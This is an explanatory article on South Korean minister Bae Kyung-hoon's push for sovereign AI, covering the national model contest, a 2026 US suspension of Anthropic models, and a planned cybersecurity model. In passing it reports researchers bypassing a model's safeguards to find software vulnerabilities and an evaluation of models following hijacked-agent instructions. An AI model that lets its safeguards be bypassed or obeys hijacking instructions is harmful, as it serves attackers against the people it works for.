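# Bae Kyung-hoon's case for South Korean sovereign AI

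## Who is Bae Kyung-hoon, and what does he want South Korea to build?

Bae Kyung-hoon, born in Seoul in 1976, is South Korea's minister of science and ICT (information and communications technology) and a deputy prime minister. From December 2020 until June 2025 he ran LG AI Research, the laboratory of the LG conglomerate, whose engineers developed a family of large AI models called EXAONE. President Lee Jae Myung nominated him as minister that month. He took office on 16 July and later became deputy prime minister. Bae argues that South Korea must build its own large AI models or come to depend on American and Chinese ones. His ministry runs a publicly funded contest to produce them, and LG AI Research is one of the contestants.

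These models are foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data, mostly text but often images and sound too. Their developers or others can then adapt them to many tasks. A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run under the terms of its licence. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability in the world at a given time, so a model can lose that status when better ones are released.

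Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and change without another country's permission. Koreans often use the phrase more broadly. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit* applies it to the whole chain from chips and electricity to data centres and finished services. Even in the narrow sense, a country can have some of these abilities without the others. A Korean hospital can download a Chinese open-weight model, then run and alter it, though nobody in Korea built it. Much of the argument over the contest in January 2026 was about whether it matters who built a model.

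### The LG years

Bae's online CV, *Kyunghoon Bae, Ph.D*, lists a doctorate in computer vision from Kwangwoon University in 2006, five years of work on robots at Samsung Thales, then jobs at SK Telecom from 2011 and LG from 2016. (English-language reports also spell his surname Baek or Paik.) LG showed the first EXAONE model, with 300 billion parameters, in December 2021. The later versions it opened to outsiders were far smaller. EXAONE 3.0, released in August 2024, had 7.8 billion, for example.

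Bae was arguing for national models before he entered politics, though his emphasis shifted from companies' spending on AI to national competitiveness. Asia Business Daily's *Baek Gyeonghun, Head of LG AI Research Institute, "New Version of ExaOne"* (2024) covers a July 2024 lecture on the island of Jeju in which Bae, speaking for LG, told company chiefs that paying Google or Microsoft high prices for AI was not always the best course. He said a firm should first work out how hard its problem was and what solving it was worth. A month later, at the launch of EXAONE 3.0, he gave "national AI competitiveness" as one of LG's aims, according to Kim, in *LG unveils Korea's 1st open source AI to take on Meta, Google*. By December, he wanted to turn EXAONE into "frontier models that represent Korea", according to a company release (LG, 2024).

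Early in 2025, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek startled the industry with its cheap and capable models. At a ministry seminar on 6 February, covered in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Experts call on Korea to form 'DeepSeek-pursuing' task force* (2025), Bae, speaking for LG, said the 32-billion-parameter version of EXAONE 3.5 had cost 7 billion won, about $5 million. He said matching OpenAI's o3, a stronger model than DeepSeek's R1, would take around 2,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs (processors used to train large models) and about 100 billion won. He argued that the state should commit at least that much to companies able to make immediate progress, instead of spreading trillions of won across many recipients.

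In March he told reporters at Nvidia's developer conference that LG would make EXAONE the country's representative sovereign AI (Asia Business Daily, *Baek Gyeonghun, Head of LG AI Research Institute, "Making Exaone a Korean Representative Sovereign AI"*, 2025). At a National Assembly hearing early that year, he warned that going without a sovereign foundation model would be akin to "forfeiting national strategic assets" (Ahn, *President Lee turns to technocrats as South Korea pushes for AI leadership*, 2025).

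These statements come from an interested party, since LG was plainly one of the companies "able to make immediate progress". Korean sceptics had already dismissed sovereign AI as "marketing jargon", according to The Diplomat, when Ha Jung-woo, then head of AI at the internet company Naver, championed it after ChatGPT arrived. DeepSeek led officials in Seoul to believe that a country without American budgets could compete, which weakened that objection but did not remove it.

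### What he promised as nominee

Lee nominated Bae on 23 June 2025, having already made Ha his adviser on AI. Two days later, Bae told reporters that he felt a duty to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI countries within two to three years, which was Lee's first campaign pledge. According to Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon, Minister of Science Nominee* (2025), he immediately added that someone should first define what "top three" means, and that even a country in third place would still be very far behind the United States and China. The caveat is fair, because a country can rise in the rankings while falling further behind the leaders.

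Asked the same day to define sovereign AI, Bae said that language barriers between models had largely gone, so a Korean model had to compete by global standards, draw on the country's strengths in manufacturing, medicine and biotechnology, and work abroad as well as at home. He did not equate sovereign AI with a model specialised in Korean. Ha's case relies much more on systems that understand Korean language, culture and law. Bae's definition is harder to meet, because even the world's best model at Korean could fail it.

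At his confirmation hearing on 14 July 2025, Bae said that South Korea should have sovereign AI by that year or the next, and that without it the country would have no "weapon" in a contest for global hegemony (Financial News, *Candidate for Minister Baek Kyung-hoon*, 2025). According to Asia Business Daily's *Confirmation Hearing Ends After 9 Hours*, he said Korea should not rely solely on foreign AI, but he did not call for self-sufficiency. He conceded that Korean developers mostly used Nvidia's GPUs and that the country still had to work out how to develop its own AI chips.

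### The contest

Bae inherited the national foundation model project, which officials had designed in the first half of 2025 under the working title "World Best LLM". (An LLM, or large language model, is a foundation model that works mainly with text.) The ministry issued the open call on 20 June, three days before his nomination. According to AI Matters' *South Korea Launches Ambitious Project to Build Homegrown AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*, the call offered places to up to five teams, which a series of evaluations would reduce to two. The teams had to aim for at least 95 percent of the performance of leading global models released in the previous six months, so the target rises whenever OpenAI or Google releases a better model.

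On 4 August 2025, with Bae now minister, the ministry chose teams led by Naver Cloud, the start-up Upstage, SK Telecom, the games company NC's AI arm and LG AI Research. Kakao and KT applied but were not chosen. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) puts the combined support at 200 billion won, in GPUs, data and other help. The state lends GPUs to Upstage, NC AI and LG, but not to SK Telecom or Naver, because they had won a separate tender to supply GPUs to the project. The ministry also bought training data for the teams to share, including holdings of the National Archives and the statistics office, and promised the chosen companies the title of "K-AI" company.

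The plan was to evaluate the five teams about every six months and drop one each time until two remained. Those two, to be chosen by the end of 2026, would receive further support through 2027. In the first round, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) counted for 40 points, ratings from a panel of ten outside experts for 35, and ratings from 49 experienced AI users for 25.

Ten of the 40 benchmark points came from a state agency's tests, twenty from thirteen widely used international tests, and ten from tests agreed with each team to fit its own goals, on which both LG and Upstage scored full marks. The teams also chose the foreign models they measured themselves against, so a team could pass its own 95 percent mark and still be some way behind the frontier. When LG unveiled its contest model, K-EXAONE, on 30 December 2025, it reported 104 percent of the benchmark performance of OpenAI's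 gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B (The Korea Times, 2025). Both are open-weight models, and OpenAI had stronger models that it had not released the weights of. Two weeks later the ministry said that LG and some others had reached 100 percent or more of their chosen targets, but that a gap to the top frontier models remained.

### What counts as home-built

The ministry's original rule admitted models that Korean teams had developed from design through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw data. It excluded foreign models that a team had only fine-tuned, or trained a little further for a particular use. The July 2025 guidelines did not include the phrase "from scratch", according to AJP's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* (2026), and nobody had to settle what the phrase meant until the teams showed their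 models.

On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up SionicAI, claimed that Upstage had derived its Solar Open 100B from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He cited a 96.8 percent similarity between certain sections of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small component of the network. The next day Upstage opened its training records at a public session broadcast on YouTube. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, argued that most language models share a standard architecture and that any two would have similar LayerNorm values. He compared the charge to finding that two English dictionaries have similar contents. Ko apologised on 3 January, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. That day Bae, as minister, wrote on Facebook that he had seen a bright future for Korean AI in the dispute, and praised what DigitalToday translated as the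 industry's "self-correction".

Naver, by contrast, admitted that one of its models used the vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, including its weights. A vision encoder turns images into numbers a language model can process. Naver said it had comparable technology of its own and could replace the encoder at any time. SK Telecom faced a milder charge over code that resembled DeepSeek's. It replied that this was inference code, which runs a finished model and is not used to train it.

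Bae posted on Facebook again on 8 January, promising an objective and fair evaluation. Asia Business Daily's *Paik Kyung-hoon and Ha Jungwoo Call for "Strict and Transparent Review"* translates him as saying that a team could keep the K-AI title only by meeting ethical standards that everyone could accept. He did not say whether a borrowed encoder broke the rules, and his ministry, a week from announcing results, would not say either.

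On 15 January the ministry dropped two teams, though everyone had expected it to drop only one. NC AI had finished last, and Naver had cleared the benchmarks but failed on originality. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) sets out the test as the ministry then explained it. A team may use open-source tools, but it must train the model end to end from freshly initialised weights, with its own architecture, data and methods. No outside licence may limit Korean control of the result, and the team must respect the licences of anything it uses. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who presented the results, said Naver had kept the encoder's weights frozen as Alibaba had trained them. Upstage and SK Telecom passed. Experts faulted the way they had credited others' work, but treated this as an ethical lapse unrelated to how they had built their models.

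Ryu said that the guidelines had contained relevant wording and examples, that officials had explained the concept at briefings, and that Naver had never asked about encoders in advance. But he also promised more detailed "from scratch" rules for the next round, with scores graded by how much of the training a team had done itself. This suggests the first rules were unclear, which may have been unfair to Naver.

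The ruling also shows that the ministry is paying for teams to learn to train models themselves. Naver had a decent case that it controlled its encoder, since the licence permits free use, modification and sale, and Alibaba cannot easily take back weights that Naver already holds. Some Korean developers told AJP that control over data and deployment matters more than where a component came from. But Ryu's objection was that teams should do the training themselves instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience", according to the transcript published in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026). That aim is defensible, since a country that has never trained an encoder may struggle to replace one when a licence changes. However, it concerns skill rather than control, and the word "sovereign" tends to obscure the difference.

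Ryu opened the vacant place to any applicant, including the two that had lost. Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reported that Naver, Kakao and NC AI all declined within days. Motif Technologies, a smaller company, took the place but lost it in the August 2026 cut.

### LG in its former chief's contest

LG came first in January with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams. On 25 June 2025, before Bae's employment at LG had formally ended, reporters had asked him whether it would be a conflict of interest if LG AI Research entered the government's project. He replied that no single company could create a whole AI ecosystem, that companies would have to cooperate widely, and that he would look at the situation comprehensively. He added that he owned no Korean shares, including LG's. At his July hearing, facing criticism for not resigning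 when nominated, he said LG had processed his departure as of 30 June and paid his severance.

The point about shares addresses the worry about money, but the rest does not address whether officials who report to LG's former chief can be seen to assess LG's work impartially. Start-up founders feared more broadly that policy under Bae and Ha would favour the two giants they came from.

The January result only partly supports that fear. Ha's old company was the one the ministry disqualified. LG also led on the international benchmarks, which leave judges little room for favour, with 14.4 points out of 20. But experts and users awarded 60 of the 100 points, and users gave LG a perfect 25. The ministry withheld the other teams' individual scores, saying that publishing them could harm the companies.

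The second evaluation, in August 2026, strengthened the complaint. LG again ranked first with the expert judges but came last of the four remaining teams on the index compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Kim (2026), in *LG Corp. Ranks First in Expert Evaluations by Dokpamo*, reports calls from the industry for the ministry to disclose the judges and their criteria. An expert panel can have good reasons to disagree with an index, but the ministry has not published them, so outsiders cannot assess them. With Bae in charge, the ministry has more reason than most to do so.

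## Why does he say Korea cannot rely on American or Chinese models?

Bae put his case against dependence most fully on 20 July 2026, at a press conference marking his first year as minister. He was speaking for the government, and he had a fresh example, because the month before Washington had cut foreigners off from two of the best American models. Going by the accounts of 서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과"*, and Lee (2026), in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, his argument runs roughly like this:

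1. Governments will control frontier models more and more tightly, almost as they control nuclear weapons.
2. A country that uses foreign models could therefore lose them suddenly, or see the price rise 20 or 100 times.
3. A country without AI of its own would have no way to refuse those terms, and would become subordinate to whoever set them.
4. South Korea should therefore build its own AI, and should also attempt a frontier model.

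Bae said that American policy had moved from promoting open models towards closed ones, and that China might eventually close the models it now lets anyone download.

The conclusion contains two goals, having some usable AI at home and matching the best in the world. The first is much easier, and an argument for one may offer little support for the other.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

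Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

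Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, when Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to its foreign Glasswing partners. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

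Four of those partners were Korean: Samsung Electronics, SK hynix, SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency. *미토스 수출 통제에 韓도 직격탄…정부 "파악 중"* (최, 2026) reports that they had joined only about ten days before the order and had barely started using the model. Bae's ministry said it was gathering the facts and discussing a response with a group led by the National Security Office. Korean AI companies were alarmed, but *'미토스 차단'에 비상 걸린 판교..."한국 독자 AI는 생존 문제"* (이데일리, 2026) found no immediate interruption to their services.

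So the direct harm to Korea was small, but the episode is good evidence that a sudden cut-off can happen. Washington gave no notice and made no exception for an ally. Between 26 and 30 June, some American organisations had Mythos 5 while Korean ones did not, which is close to what Bae fears.

It is much weaker evidence of lasting exclusion. The stated worry was a hole in the safeguards, and nothing suggests that Washington wanted leverage over Seoul. A Korean company that lost Fable 5 could have switched the same evening to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best public model. 이 (2026), who teaches at Gachon University and supports Bae's policy, argues in the column *독파모와 프런티어 AI를 계속 가져가야 하는 다섯 가지 이유* that if Korean industry and government networks had run on the two models, they would have stopped for three weeks. Only systems with no fallback would have stopped, and a competent operator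 would have one.

Ha Jung-woo, who became standing vice chairman of the presidential AI strategy council in August, was more careful. He said at his first press conference in the job, on 31 August, that export controls on top models could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). He seems right. Anthropic has since promised American officials earlier access to its most capable models for testing before release. This may prevent another abrupt recall, but it also gives those officials a chance to object before any foreigner has seen the model.

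The nuclear comparison goes further than the events of June support. Governments do not let companies sell nuclear warheads, but the American government let Anthropic resume selling Fable 5 to the world within three weeks. The comparison is also awkward for Bae because South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies on American ones for deterrence, an arrangement its governments have generally called an alliance.

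### Would the price really rise a hundredfold?

What happened in June had nothing to do with prices. Neither report of the press conference gives a basis for the figures of 20 and 100, which read more like illustrations than forecasts.

The best evidence for Bae's case comes from 이, who describes how OpenAI closed new sign-ups to its $200-a-month plan for nearly three weeks in September, then reopened it with half the previous usage allowance. That roughly doubles the price for heavy users, who had little notice and no say, but the increase is far less than twentyfold.

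이 also argues that the bill can grow even if prices stay the same. Software agents consume far more model output than people do, so a company that replaces staff time with AI sends abroad money it used to pay in Korean wages. South Korea's deficit in knowledge services reached $6.44 billion in the first half of 2026, its largest since late 2010. However, as 이 acknowledges, the Bank of Korea says AI does not yet account for a large part of the deficit.

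Competition should limit any seller's power over price. At the same press conference, Bae praised Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot, for competing with frontier models at low cost. Anyone with enough GPUs can host such a model and sell access to it, subject to its licence. As long as good open-weight models keep appearing, an American company that raised its prices twentyfold would lose most of its Korean customers. If China stopped releasing them, the risk of such an increase would be much more serious, so Bae's warning about price depends heavily on his guess about Chinese policy.

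### A model for cyber defence

Bae's most concrete use for home-built AI is defending computer systems. On 16 July 2026, at a policy briefing chaired by President Lee, he announced a model specialised in cybersecurity. He said AI can easily find and exploit weaknesses in software, so the country had to prepare its defences. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) quotes him as promising the model "within this year", by training the country's existing sovereign models on security data.

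Four days later, he said developers would fine-tune Korea's existing models using security data and vulnerability scenarios, and public bodies would start using the result before the end of 2026. The government would then consider whether private companies could have it late in the year or early in 2027. Bae said such a model could identify a wide range of vulnerabilities "at the current level of technology", but he did not say it would equal Mythos.

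Bidding closed on 26 August. Naver Cloud and LG CNS, the LG group's IT services company, had been preparing separate bids but teamed up on the last day (최, 2026, *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'*). That put the makers of Naver's HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE on one team, against SK Telecom and Upstage. The Naver team won in early September. Naver, which the ministry dropped from its model contest in January, now leads the state's most sensitive AI project, with Bae's former laboratory as a partner.

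A finished model seems unlikely by the end-of-December deadline, though an early version might reach a few agencies by then. 김 (2026) spoke to the security companies involved on 3 September for *보안 특화모델 참여 보안기업들 "역할 아직 분배 안해"*, and found that the consortium had not yet divided the work among its 32 participating organisations. 김 expected them to spend the five months before an interim evaluation settling roles and plans, and to begin development in earnest only after that. Five months from early September is early February 2027, after public bodies were supposed to be using the model. On 22 November, 박 (2026), in *[사이버보안, 패러다임 전환]〈3〉보안 특화 AI, 사업화 청사진 마련해야*, still described the project as in development, and reported calls for clearer terms on collaboration and revenue so that security companies would share their most valuable data.

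The winning companies defend the project much as Bae does. Jeon Eun-sook, who runs LG CNS's security business, said on 10 September that some people had asked why Korea should build such a model when it could use Mythos. She answered that export controls on new models keep recurring and that a country cannot leave its cyber defence to others, as 남 (2026) reports in *"해외 의존엔 한계"…LG CNS, '미토스급' 한국형 보안 AI 개발할 것*. In an interview with 장 (2026), in *[인터뷰] 2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것"*, Naver said that Korea needs a model it can use in a national crisis without foreign help, and that it was committing 4,000 of its own GPUs, worth about 200 billion won. Both companies profit from this argument, although Naver is also spending its own money on the project.

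Kim Seung-joo, a professor of information security at Korea University, says in 박 (2026), in *[뉴스줌인] K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건* that the government must decide whether it wants to use a sovereign model or to build cybersecurity AI that can compete with the world's best. These aims can conflict, because attackers will not restrict themselves to Korean software, and a team that must start from a Korean model may build a weaker defender than a team free to start from the strongest open-weight model available.

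Some systems have weaknesses that no government would want to describe to a model running on a foreign company's servers. For those systems, a somewhat weaker model on Korean machines may be better. Anthropic found that several less capable models could spot the flaws in the Amazon report, which supports Bae's case by suggesting that routine defensive work does not always need a frontier model. But those flaws were simple, and one of the less capable models was Chinese.

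### National safety and superintelligence

Bae went further in a Facebook post on 30 September, covered in 서 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*. After press reports that the government might wind down the national foundation model project in favour of a frontier one, he wrote that both would go ahead. He argued that the gap between countries with frontier AI and those without could become far wider than it is now, and called frontier AI a national strategic asset.

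In a further post on 6 October, Bae wrote that South Korea should acquire the capacity to lead AI development, taking into account even the possibility of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. According to the summary by 박 (2026) in *배경훈 부총리 "프런티어 AI, 초지능 발전 역량 확보 차원"*, Bae regards both the existing contest and the frontier effort as directly tied to national safety, as well as to the economy and science. The contest gives companies and researchers a base from which to develop AI themselves and spread it through industry and public services. The frontier effort is meant to build on that base and reach the world's best reasoning and problem-solving.

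He defended the same position in the National Assembly that day. Park Jeong-ha, of the opposition People Power Party, said the results fell far short of the publicity and asked whether the government had offered only a rosy blueprint. Bae replied that AI had advanced faster than expected, and that Korea now needed frontier AI for cybersecurity and problems nobody had been able to solve (서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "'AI 대장동' 우려에…배경훈 부총리 "독파모 성과 내고 있다""*).

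If superintelligence is near, Korea has more reason to worry about access, because governments would guard such systems more closely and going without them would do more harm. That doesn't mean a Korean attempt would help. A model that arrived a year or two behind the leaders might leave the country almost as exposed as before, at much greater expense. Bae has linked frontier models to Koreans' safety most clearly in cyber defence, where the value of a Korean model would depend on how good a model the defenders need.

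### Open weights, other suppliers and Nvidia

이 thinks AI is a strategic asset as well as an industrial technology. According to 이, the common objection is that Koreans should simply use foreign models, because American ones perform better and Chinese open-weight ones are cheap. 이 grants that this would be reasonable if AI were only an industrial technology.

Open weights are the hardest part of the objection for Bae to answer, because neither Beijing nor Moonshot can switch off a model that a Korean company has already downloaded. Bae replies that China may close its models in future, but this would affect only the supply of new ones. Losing that supply would matter, because a model that nobody updates loses value as others improve, and does so quickly in cybersecurity. Still, the company could keep using the model it has while it looked for another. Bae also told the Assembly on 6 October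 that the contest's third round aims to come close to the open models in use around the world, which implies that the Korean ones are still behind. A buyer who chooses a Korean model for continuity is therefore probably giving up some quality for now.

He replies that open weights are also risky, because users can strip out the safeguards and it is hard to verify what is hidden in the weights. He cites a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, in which DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions when an attacker tried to hijack an agent. That is a serious concern for a bank or a ministry. But the evaluation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, so it cannot show that Korean models are safer, and users can strip the safeguards from a Korean open-weight model too.

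Buying from several suppliers would have dealt with most of the trouble in June. It would not help if all of them were American, because one government could restrict them all. Combining an American service with a downloaded Chinese model is a much better hedge, since Washington and Beijing are unlikely to cut Korea off together, and Beijing could not take back the download. 이 accepts a good deal of this. He wants public contracts to require that agencies can switch models, and thinks much everyday work does not need the best model. But he also wants a Korean model as an "emergency light" for government, finance and defence. Bae had made a similar argument in mid-2026, at a press conference for the government's first year in office. He said partnerships could not replace Korea's own capability, because Korea needed that capability to apply AI in ways that suited it (The Investor). This is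 a weak argument against open-weight models, since Koreans can adapt them as they like.

Building its own models would not end Korea's dependence on American chips. Bae has conceded since his confirmation hearing that Korean developers rely on Nvidia, and his estimate for a Mythos-class model assumes about 10,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs. A government that can stop exports of a model can also stop exports of chips. Asked about suppliers at the mid-2026 press conference, he said that AMD and Intel could also be partners, but that it was more important for the government to include Korean AI chips in its purchases. Buying from AMD and Intel would protect Korea against a shortage at Nvidia but not against a US export ban, since both companies are American too. In July he spoke of a Korean "full stack" that combines models, services and Korean-made AI processors, which would be a better solution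 if those processors could train large models at a competitive cost.

The objection is weaker against a modest programme than against an ambitious one. GPUs already installed in a Korean data centre would keep working after an embargo, and so would the models Koreans had trained on them. An embargo would mainly prevent the next, larger training run, and a country trying to keep up with the frontier needs a larger run every year or so.

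A domestic backup is therefore much easier to justify than a Korean rival to Mythos. A decent second-rank model on Korean hardware would be enough for an interruption like the one in June, though downloaded weights could do much of the same work. Korea would need a frontier model only if it were excluded for years and weaker models could not do the jobs that matter. Both are possible, and Ha assumed something similar in August when he said that unequal access to leading models could open gaps in "national capabilities". But an eighteen-day interruption in June is weak evidence for this. At the same press conference, Ha insisted that Korea keep the ability to make frontier models but also asked whether the national foundation model project was still viable.

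## Why does he want Korean data and open models?

The risk of losing access to foreign models could justify building a Korean model even if it were no better than its rivals. Bae also argues that Korean developers could serve some users better than foreign ones do, if they had the right data and built for those users' needs. He made most of these arguments as minister. He has also promised to share the results, which goes well beyond what LG did when he ran its laboratory.

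### Data that companies struggle to get

On 17 July 2025, after his inauguration ceremony, Bae told reporters that Korea was seriously short of public and private data for training AI. Asia Business Daily's *Baek Kyun, New Science and ICT Minister* gets his name wrong, but Financial News' *Bae Kyung-hoon, Minister of Science and ICT, Inaugurated* (2025) confirms that he met the press that day. He said that experts create the best data and companies have trouble obtaining it, so the government should buy it and help distribute it. Earlier state efforts had not gone beyond basic knowledge, and he wanted specialised material. In his inaugural address, he also promised a national platform for high-quality training data.

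The policy predates Bae. On 23 June his ministry had opened a four-week call for institutions willing to provide data and offered to help them process it, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Collecting Training Data for Domestic AI"... Government Seeks Public-Private Data Providers*. Bae added the emphasis on experts. It makes economic sense because a set of medical scans labelled by specialists costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy, so the state can pay once for a set that several teams need.

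By July 2026 he was also talking about data for "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the world. He wanted a laboratory with about 10,000 robots that could produce synthetic data (machine-generated training data), a system for trading the data companies produce, and looser rules on data use. He gave the country a year to set this up and three years to show results, as 서 reports. Ha Jung-woo raised a related concern in August 2026, saying that skilled workers at smaller regional manufacturers are ageing and that the state should help record what they know before it is lost. For copyrighted work he proposed licences and a share of the revenue, according to the interview by 최 and 안.

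All this is a good argument for collecting Korean data but a weaker one for building Korean models, since a steelmaker could use the same records to fine-tune a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers, without showing them to anyone abroad. The best reply is probably that a team that does its own pre-training can mix in specialised data from the start, which may teach a model more than fine-tuning does later. That seems most plausible for data unlike anything on the web, such as sensor readings from a blast furnace. The ministry could test this by training a Korean model and a Chinese open-weight one on the same data and comparing them on the same factory tasks.

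### Which languages need help?

Bae's best-known remark about scarce language data concerns other countries' languages. At the July 2026 press conference, he said the open web doesn't have enough data in languages such as Mongolian and Tibetan to run a real service. The government was discussing whether to gather more data for each partner country and train its models further on it. Most Tibetan speakers live in China, which is an unlikely customer, so he was presumably illustrating the problem rather than naming likely buyers.

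He has relied much less on the Korean language as an argument. As nominee in June 2025 he said language barriers between models had largely gone, and on 17 July he warned against foundation models that are "only usable in Korea". Korean consumers seem to agree that foreign models speak their language well enough. 이 cites 23.45 million monthly ChatGPT users in South Korea in April 2026, nearly half the population. That doesn't show that ChatGPT can draft a Korean contract as well as a Korean model can, but it makes it hard to believe that ChatGPT is generally bad at Korean.

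South Korean models had no clear lead in Korean even when foreign models were much weaker than they are now. *KMMLU* (Son et al., 2024) tested models on about 35,000 questions from Korean exams. Neither OpenAI's GPT-4 nor Naver's HyperCLOVA X exceeded 60 percent, and the best publicly available model had been trained mainly on English and Chinese. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores don't show which is best today, but they suggest that being built in Korea was never enough to make a model better at Korean. Bae is right to leave this argument mostly to Ha.

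### Being chosen by Korean industry

In a post on 30 September 2026, Bae wrote that Koreans should take seriously the fact that many workplaces still use Chinese open-weight models, and that the next goal of the national foundation model project should be AI that people in those workplaces choose, rather than a few more benchmark points (서). *배경훈 "독파모·프런티어 AI 함께 간다"…韓 AI 전략 '두 축'* (김, 2026) lists his criteria as cost, speed, security and specialised expertise. The uses he had in mind include manufacturing, finance, medicine and public services.

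The reasoning is sound. A bank sorting documents or a factory checking parts for faults may send a model millions of similar requests. A small model that is accurate enough, answers quickly and runs on the company's own machines can be a better buy than a frontier model. Bae gave company chiefs much the same advice in July 2024, when he worked for LG.

He has changed his mind, though, about who should get public support. Speaking for LG in February 2025, he wanted the state to concentrate its money on companies able to make immediate progress. In the September post he said the government should think less about whom to eliminate and more about how to "grow more possibilities", and should also provide computing power for start-ups and smaller firms. He explains that GPUs were scarce when officials designed the project and are now more plentiful. That is a fair reason, although his ministry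 still plans to eliminate one of the three remaining teams in February 2027.

Is anyone choosing Korean models yet? Bae gave the cabinet some examples on 25 August 2026, which 박 (2026), in *배경훈 "AI 모델은 국가 안보"…독자 AI 글로벌 톱티어 도전*, sets out:

| Company | Use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | Preparing for lawsuits | 45.7 percent less time |
| LG AI Research | Finding new cosmetic materials | One day instead of 22 months |
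| Upstage | Reviewing research budgets | 78 percent less time for reviewers |
| Motif Technologies | Responding to equipment faults in steelmaking | 30 percent less time |

These figures are impressive if they hold up, but they compare using AI with not using it. None of them shows that a Chinese model would have done worse, which a buyer choosing between the two would want to know. LG's materials tool is also a specialised system, so its success may have little to do with the general model LG entered in the contest.

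A better sign is that an Upstage model reached ninth place in the world by daily use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. But a daily ranking can change quickly, and it doesn't show how many of the users were Korean manufacturers.

The government also plans to make Korean models the default on its own administrative network, and to offer the public a service called "AI for Everyone" that runs on them. The beta was due in September 2026 and the full launch in December. These programmes will give the developers users and feedback. But an official who uses the default model has not chosen it, so the ministry should not count that use when it judges whether Bae has met his goal.

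In the private market, Korean developers can't undercut the many free Chinese models on the price of the model itself. They have to offer lower running costs, better support or expertise that the Chinese models lack. In early October the ministry said it would adapt the existing project models for particular industries, according to Electronic Times, and specialising in this way is probably the right way to compete.

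### Selling the whole package abroad

Bae wants to offer his Korean "full stack" to other governments too. It would include an operating platform and Korean NPUs, which are chips designed specifically for AI. The state-funded Korea Development Institute's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026) describes a similar ministry package that also includes cloud infrastructure. The idea is to support everything needed to run AI in a data centre instead of selling chips alone.

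Bae told reporters in July 2026 that many countries in the European Union, the Middle East and South-East Asia would rather work with Korea than with the United States or China, because they see it as an equal partner. In October he told the National Assembly that many countries had already asked to cooperate, as 서 and 안 report. He may well be right that they are interested, since other countries have the same worries about Washington and Beijing as Korea does. But expressing interest is much easier than signing a contract, and neither account mentions a contract.

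Korean NPUs need customers at home first. On 20 August Bae promised more support for full-stack trials, to quickly build up successful cases of the chips' use in working data centres (서 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "GPU만 꽂는 데이터센터 안돼...국산 NPU 실증·글로벌 진출 지원"*). This suggests there are few such cases to show foreign buyers so far.

Bae's argument that it is dangerous to depend on a single foreign supplier also applies to Korea's customers. If Mongolia bought its models, chips and platform from Korea, Seoul could cut it off or raise the price. Korea could reduce that danger by giving buyers the model weights and the right to keep running and changing them, which makes openness a useful selling point.

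### Open on what terms?

On 17 July 2025, the same day he called for more data, Bae said that start-ups and universities would join the project's consortia and that "the results will be shared as open source". He also said that the whole population and all institutions should be able to use the models.

People often use "open source" loosely in AI. In the strict sense, anyone may use, study, change and share an open-source system for any purpose, and gets enough information to do so. A developer that releases only the weights may keep its training data and methods secret, and its licence may forbid commercial use. For a Korean manufacturer, a ban on commercial use would usually matter more than the missing data.

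LG's releases under Bae restricted commercial use. The company published the weights of EXAONE 3.0 in August 2024 and of EXAONE 3.5 that December under a licence marked "NC", for non-commercial. Researchers could download and test the models, but a business that wanted to build a product on them needed a separate agreement with LG. This was a reasonable choice for a company spending its own money, but it fell far short of letting all institutions use the results, and it may have helped Chinese models with more generous licences win Korean users.

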